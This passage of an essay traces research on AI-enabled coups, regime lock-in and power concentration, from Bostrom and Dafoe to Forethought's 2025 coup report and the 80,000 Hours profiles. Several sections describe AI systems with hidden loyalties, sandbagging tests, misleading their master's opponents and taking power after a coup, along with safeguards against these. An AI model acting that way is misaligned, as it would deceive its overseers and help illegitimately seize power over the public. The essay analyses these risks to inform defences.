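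One person involved in making grants replied that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions in any funding decision he made. Another wrote that whoever had warned them "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". A third, who ran EA Funds, said the organization was interested in funding criticism of popular ideas. Another reader thought the paper was poorly argued because it attempted too much. This reader also asked what people had actually done to try to prevent publication, and whether anyone had threatened to withdraw funding.

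These assurances do not show that the fear had no effect, since people can censor themselves over a threat that does not exist. But the senior scholars were afraid of criticising the movement's leading figures, whereas research on AI and totalitarianism would have developed a warning that Bostrom and Dafoe had themselves given. Fear of losing money could have discouraged someone from attacking Bostrom's surveillance scheme, but it does not explain well why nobody followed up Dafoe's remarks about lie detectors and robot soldiers. FHI was also not short of money in general; the university's limits on hiring constrained it more, and they would have held back research on every subject.

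Politics might have been a more delicate matter than money. David Krueger wanted to keep extinction separate from other harms partly because he thought the others became political too easily. Dafoe was careful about politics too. In the podcast interview he discussed Vladimir Putin's widely reported remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which Putin had apparently made off the cuff while praising schoolchildren's science projects. Dafoe warned that talk of an arms race could help to start one, because a country that thinks its rival is racing has a reason to race too. Yet he went on studying races. If politics made GovAI's members cautious, that caution seems to have affected how they spoke about a subject more than whether they studied it.

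Several of the people who might have done the research also left Oxford. By the end of 2021, Dafoe was working at DeepMind, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe were working at OpenAI. Oxford lost their experience, but they left too late for this to explain what GovAI left out in 2018 and 2019. The moves alone do not show why anyone took a job or whether it changed what they were willing to write. Dafoe had already said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that leading AI companies were well placed to set good standards, and had praised Alphabet, DeepMind's owner, for supporting safety research and developing self-driving cars carefully.

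### Why did interest grow after 2023?

By 2025 several groups were writing about how AI could concentrate power. An explanation for why there was so little research earlier is more convincing if it also explains this change.

Part of the growth may simply reflect that far more people were working on AI governance. If one work in 95 is about concentrated power and the field grows tenfold, it will produce about ten such works even if nobody thinks the subject is more important than before. Finding out whether opinions had changed would require comparing shares rather than totals, but the count of GovAI's publications stops in 2021.

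Dafoe's remark about short timelines implies that interest in domestic politics should have fallen after 2022, when many people came to think that artificial general intelligence might arrive within ten years, but it rose. The remark may have given a real reason for neglect in 2018 that later stopped applying. Dafoe had treated the danger as one of gradual change in forms of government, whereas Forethought's report on coups described leaders who could seize power soon after the necessary AI systems existed, a danger that becomes more urgent as those systems get closer.

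A preference for work on races and misalignment does not explain the growth in research well, because both dangers seemed at least as pressing as before. The arrival of specialists does not fully explain it either, since Kulveit and colleagues did not cite Acemoglu and Robinson. There is also no clear sign that funders changed their minds first and researchers followed.

Improvements in AI fit the timing much better. Before 2022 it was easy to regard an AI that could do an official's or an engineer's work as distant or improbable. Chatbots that could write reports and computer programs made it much easier to imagine a ruler who replaced his staff with software, or an economy that no longer needed most of its workers. The later writers concentrated on these possibilities more than on the cameras and lie detectors in Dafoe's list, as one would expect if better AI had drawn their attention to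 the subject. Still, distance alone cannot have been the obstacle, since superintelligence was more distant and attracted much more attention. Dafoe had also insisted that surveillance and robotic repression needed nothing beyond the AI of 2017.

The lack of a specific research project also fits as an explanation. Dafoe's two sentences on robust totalitarianism did not identify a person, a method or a possible safeguard, whereas Forethought's writers could ask how the head of an AI company might give a military system a secret loyalty and what sort of inspection would find it. Better AI probably helped too, because it is easier to plan an inspection of a system that resembles one already in use.

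## Which later studies took up the question, and what did they add?

Dafoe had left open how a totalitarian regime could survive a war or a change of leader. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman tried to explain this in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Forethought's *Carl Shulman* page dates to October 2022. That was several weeks before ChatGPT came out, so this study, at least, did not depend on the chatbots that made automated governments easier to imagine.

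Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had claimed that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he had already admitted that his case was "pretty hand-wavy" and that he had no in-depth report to support it, only some informal notes by Riedel.

### How could a regime last for a million years?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defined lock-in as a change in which the long-run future of some feature of the world, such as its rulers' values, goes from uncertain to much more predictable. They argued that AI would make lock-in feasible, but said little about how likely it was. They assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but not superintelligence.

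A lasting regime first has to preserve its goals. Founders usually leave behind books and laws, and nobody can ask them later what they meant. The people who wrote the Bible, for instance, cannot tell us what they would have thought about the dilemmas that new technology creates. A ruler with AGI could instead leave behind a digital copy of his own brain, or an AI that had discussed difficult cases with him at length. When a new problem came up, the regime could start a fresh copy and ask for its judgement.

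Digital storage can keep such a mind intact for a very long time. Suppose that the regime keeps three copies of every bit of data, and that each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a year. If the regime trusts the majority, its chance of getting a bit wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

With five copies it is about 0.00001. The regime can then repair the faulty copies and start the next year with all of them working. If it keeps the copies in different parts of the world, a single earthquake or fire cannot destroy them all.

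The machines would also have to keep obeying. An AI that runs a country has to keep learning, and Finnveden and his co-authors could not rule out that learning would change its goals. They suggested that the regime could frequently reset its machines to a version it had already tested, and use less experienced machines to supervise more experienced ones. It could have many fresh copies consider each hard decision, with the evidence presented to them in different orders. If some argument kept changing the machines' conclusions, the regime could forbid anyone to study it. In the extreme case, it could stop philosophy and technological progress altogether.

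Preventing a ruler's death would largely solve the problem of succession, which Bryan Caplan thought was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Forethought's lock-in paper cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. That suggests most dictators lose power in other ways. A ruler who avoided death would gain little unless he also replaced the officers and officials who might overthrow him.

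### What would it take to watch everyone?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman considered a regime that had replaced those people with loyal machines and had no military or economic rival. It could assign an AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting as much computing power as a human brain probably uses cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year. Bostrom had imagined watching everyone for $140 per person a year, so the price would have to fall by a factor of about 626. Computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade, depending on the estimate. At those rates, the fall would take between about 11 and 36 years. Current chip technology is approaching physical limits, which could slow the fall, but a much richer world could afford more than $140 per person.

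They doubted that the regime would need to watch people so closely. It would have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from escaping into space, but it probably would not have to control what they read or believed, because their opinions could not threaten it. A regime could therefore be extremely robust without being totalitarian, although its ruler might still interfere in people's private lives out of conviction.

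The argument depends heavily on the absence of rivals. The authors imagined that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set up the regime. Like Bostrom's singleton, it would have no foreign enemies, so the argument does not show that a dictatorship with hostile neighbours could last. The argument also depends on AI that reliably obeys. The authors thought this would be easier for a regime than for a company, because a regime without competitors can test its machines with slow and expensive methods. They were still less certain about keeping machines loyal than about storing goals or suppressing rebels.

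They were especially confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop changing. They also thought it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it never met aliens.

A ruler would have to decide whether to keep the power to change the regime's goals later. Someone who threatened or impersonated him might be able to use that power, but giving it up would make any early mistake permanent. This might discourage a cautious ruler, but he could delay the choice by first making the regime stable for a few decades, then using that time to make it stable for centuries. A democracy could protect itself with similar methods, by making its constitution hard to change except through a vote.

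### How could a small group take over?

In an April 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied an earlier step, the seizure of power in a country that still has working courts and elections. The report is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning political strategy and hacking. They worried that leaders could have AI workers that openly obeyed only them, that AI systems could have hidden loyalties, and that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

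A leader could get an obedient workforce before he planned a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a country under threat hurries to buy robot soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The designers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but do not make clear which comes first. If he later gives an illegal order, the robots may obey it. The scenario adds an explanation, missing from Dafoe's work, of how an elected president might get an automated army.

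Hidden loyalties could begin inside an AI company. Its chief executive could replace most of the researchers with AI that obeys him, then order it to build a new generation that secretly serves him. Each generation would pass this loyalty on to the next, until one of them controlled weapons. This partly answers the objection that a ruler with robot soldiers would still depend on engineers, because the engineers would be machines too. Researchers have already trained AI systems to hide their goals, but Davidson and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very hard to add a secret loyalty to a prominent system unnoticed. Adding one would become easier if AI did the work and the company's AI was much better than its inspectors' AI.

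Access to the best AI could become concentrated because fewer companies can afford to develop it, because one company automates its research and pulls ahead, or because a government merges the companies into a national project. Within the leading project, a few executives or officials might then keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves. These dangers reinforce each other. A secretly loyal AI could deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimated it, and could give misleading advice to its master's opponents.

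The plotters might not need a large force. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which Hadshar wrote later in 2025, points out that 150 soldiers once overthrew the president of Gabon and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A small force can win if everyone else believes that resistance is hopeless. In another scenario from the coup report, plotters succeed without robot soldiers by hacking the AI adviser that most officers use and making it tell all of them at once that the army already supports the coup.

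The table shows the report's four ways to stage a coup with military AI, with one of the safeguards it proposes for each.

| Route | What makes it possible | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Robot soldiers obey one leader | Designers give his orders too much weight | Several officials must approve major orders |
| Robot soldiers secretly serve someone else | Inspectors miss the hidden loyalty | The military uses AI from several independent developers |
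| Plotters hack the robots | Many systems share the same weakness | Defenders use AI to find and fix weaknesses first |
| Someone builds a private army in secret | Automated factories have no workers who might talk | Several government bodies oversee weapons research |

Davidson and his co-authors also wanted auditors to examine the data and code that went into an AI, as well as its behaviour. Developers could store a digital fingerprint of each finished system in several places, so that anyone could tell whether someone had altered the system. More tentatively, the authors suggested that countries might forbid autonomous weapons from firing on their own citizens and leave any human rebellion to human soldiers. If a country kept enough human soldiers, this would preserve the check that Dafoe was afraid of losing.

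Requiring several people to approve an order protects well against a coup if they decide independently. If each of three officers has a 10 per cent chance of supporting a coup, the chance that all three do is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. But a president who appoints the officers can look for three who will agree.

The authors admitted that a leader might remove many of the safeguards on his way to power, but replied that some would be hard for one person to remove, and that many people would try to seize power only if they happened to get an easy opportunity. They also thought that powerful people have reason to support the safeguards while nobody knows who will be in a position to stage a coup. This argument has the same weakness as a similar one that Bostrom and colleagues had made for sharing wealth, because the head of the leading AI company already has a good idea who might be in that position.

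### Would the machines hand over the power?

A LessWrong commenter on Forethought's report argued that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take over, because the plotter would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him and could not easily use people to control them. The report accepts that AI systems that only pretended to be loyal might carry out a coup and later take power for themselves. Fear of this might deter some plotters.

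A more basic difficulty is that the argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, so its evidence consists of scenarios and coups that did not involve AI. When Davidson announced Forethought's report, he called the risk comparable in importance to a takeover by AI itself, and much more neglected. He may be right, but the argument that a small group could gain exclusive access to powerful AI is much weaker if automated research speeds up progress only slightly and competitors can keep up.

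*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, argued that competitors would soon match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can help people carry out cyberattacks. That would make it harder for one company to dominate. But it also argued that wider access would reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a country at a critical moment. To avoid both dangers, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had proposed sharing the most dangerous abilities with several trusted bodies, such as auditors and legislators, instead of with everyone.

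They also advised governments not to merge AI development into a single project unless this was necessary to reduce other risks. A single project could end a race and spend more on safety, but nobody outside it might be able to find a hidden loyalty. Bostrom and Dafoe had left a similar choice open when they discussed central control. The newer report explains the dangers of centralisation in much more detail but does not say how large the other risks must be to justify centralisation.

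Hadshar herself later had doubts about focusing on coups. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she said that searching AI systems for secret loyalties was useful but narrow, and might only change who seized power. For example, closer government supervision of AI companies could stop an executive from taking over but make it easier for an official. She preferred measures that would help in many situations, such as giving legislators, judges and investigative journalists access to the most capable AI.

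### From coups to concentrated power

80,000 Hours first covered the subject in a short profile, *AI-enabled power grabs*, which drew largely on the coup report. Hadshar's longer profile also covers ways power could become concentrated without a coup. One is the loss of workers' bargaining power, which the essays on gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse also describe.

One country or company could also outgrow the rest of the world. If a country produced 60 per cent of world output and grew by 20 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would produce more than 99 per cent after 28 years. According to the profile, this is harder than it sounds, because the country would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some trade, and keep its technology from spreading. It would also have to accept the risk that a faction inside the country might later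 outgrow everyone else in the same way.

The profile's most distinctive addition is "epistemic interference", meaning damage to people's ability to understand what is happening and resist it together. Dafoe had hoped that AI advisers would help citizens take part in politics. Hadshar worried that people would come to depend on such advisers because events were moving so fast, and that the advisers might subtly favour the companies that built them. Elections might then continue without voters noticing that a few companies had influenced the choice of candidates and what people thought of them. She acknowledged that researchers had studied this less than coups or economic change, and that people might be hard to manipulate.

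80,000 Hours knew of "a few dozen people" working to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration through AI, and fewer who did so full time. As of September 2025, it knew of only one public round of grants on the subject, worth $4 million, although private funders offered more. In 2024 it had known of nobody who worked entirely on stable totalitarianism, but that is a narrower subject, so comparing the two figures does not measure growth exactly. Its profile also lists six organisations that had done research on power concentration or were interested in it, and GovAI is not among them.

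80,000 Hours now ranked the problem among the most pressing in the world, but it advised most readers to keep it in mind instead of working on it directly. It feared that clumsy efforts could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or lead each side to try to seize it before the others did. These fears could keep the number of researchers low even if the subject is important.

### What do the companies tell their machines?

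OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that would unduly concentrate power, but that promise does not specify which orders an AI system should refuse. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which forbids them to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. It also instructs them not to help with illegitimate concentrations of power even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters.

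This is close to what the coup report had asked developers to do. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company also has specialised models that do not fully fit it. Anthropic could rewrite the document, and a model may not always follow it. Outsiders would therefore still need a way to check how the company trained its models and who could change them.

### Who carried the ideas forward?

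Some of the later writers had been in contact with the Oxford group. Dafoe's agenda and the desiderata paper both thank Shulman and Hadshar. Shulman later co-wrote the lock-in paper and commented on the coup report, and Hadshar co-wrote the coup report and wrote the 80,000 Hours profile. The coup report also thanks Markus Anderljung, who worked on compute at GovAI. Davidson and Finnveden did most of their research for the report while working at Open Philanthropy, which had funded FHI and GovAI.

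Bostrom clearly influenced the lock-in paper. According to *What is lock-in*, Riedel used Bostrom's concept of a singleton in his 2021 definition of lock-in. The lock-in paper cites *Superintelligence*, the article on the vulnerable world hypothesis, and Caplan's chapter from the book that Bostrom co-edited, but not Dafoe's agenda, the desiderata paper, or Garfinkel's essay on democracy.

The reading list in the 80,000 Hours profile does not include them either. It does recommend a paper on designing AI that obeys the law, whose lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, had earlier led the work on the Windfall Clause. The later writers thus took some concepts from Bostrom, but did not openly build on Dafoe's agenda when they worked out how someone might seize power. Dafoe may still have influenced them through mutual contacts.
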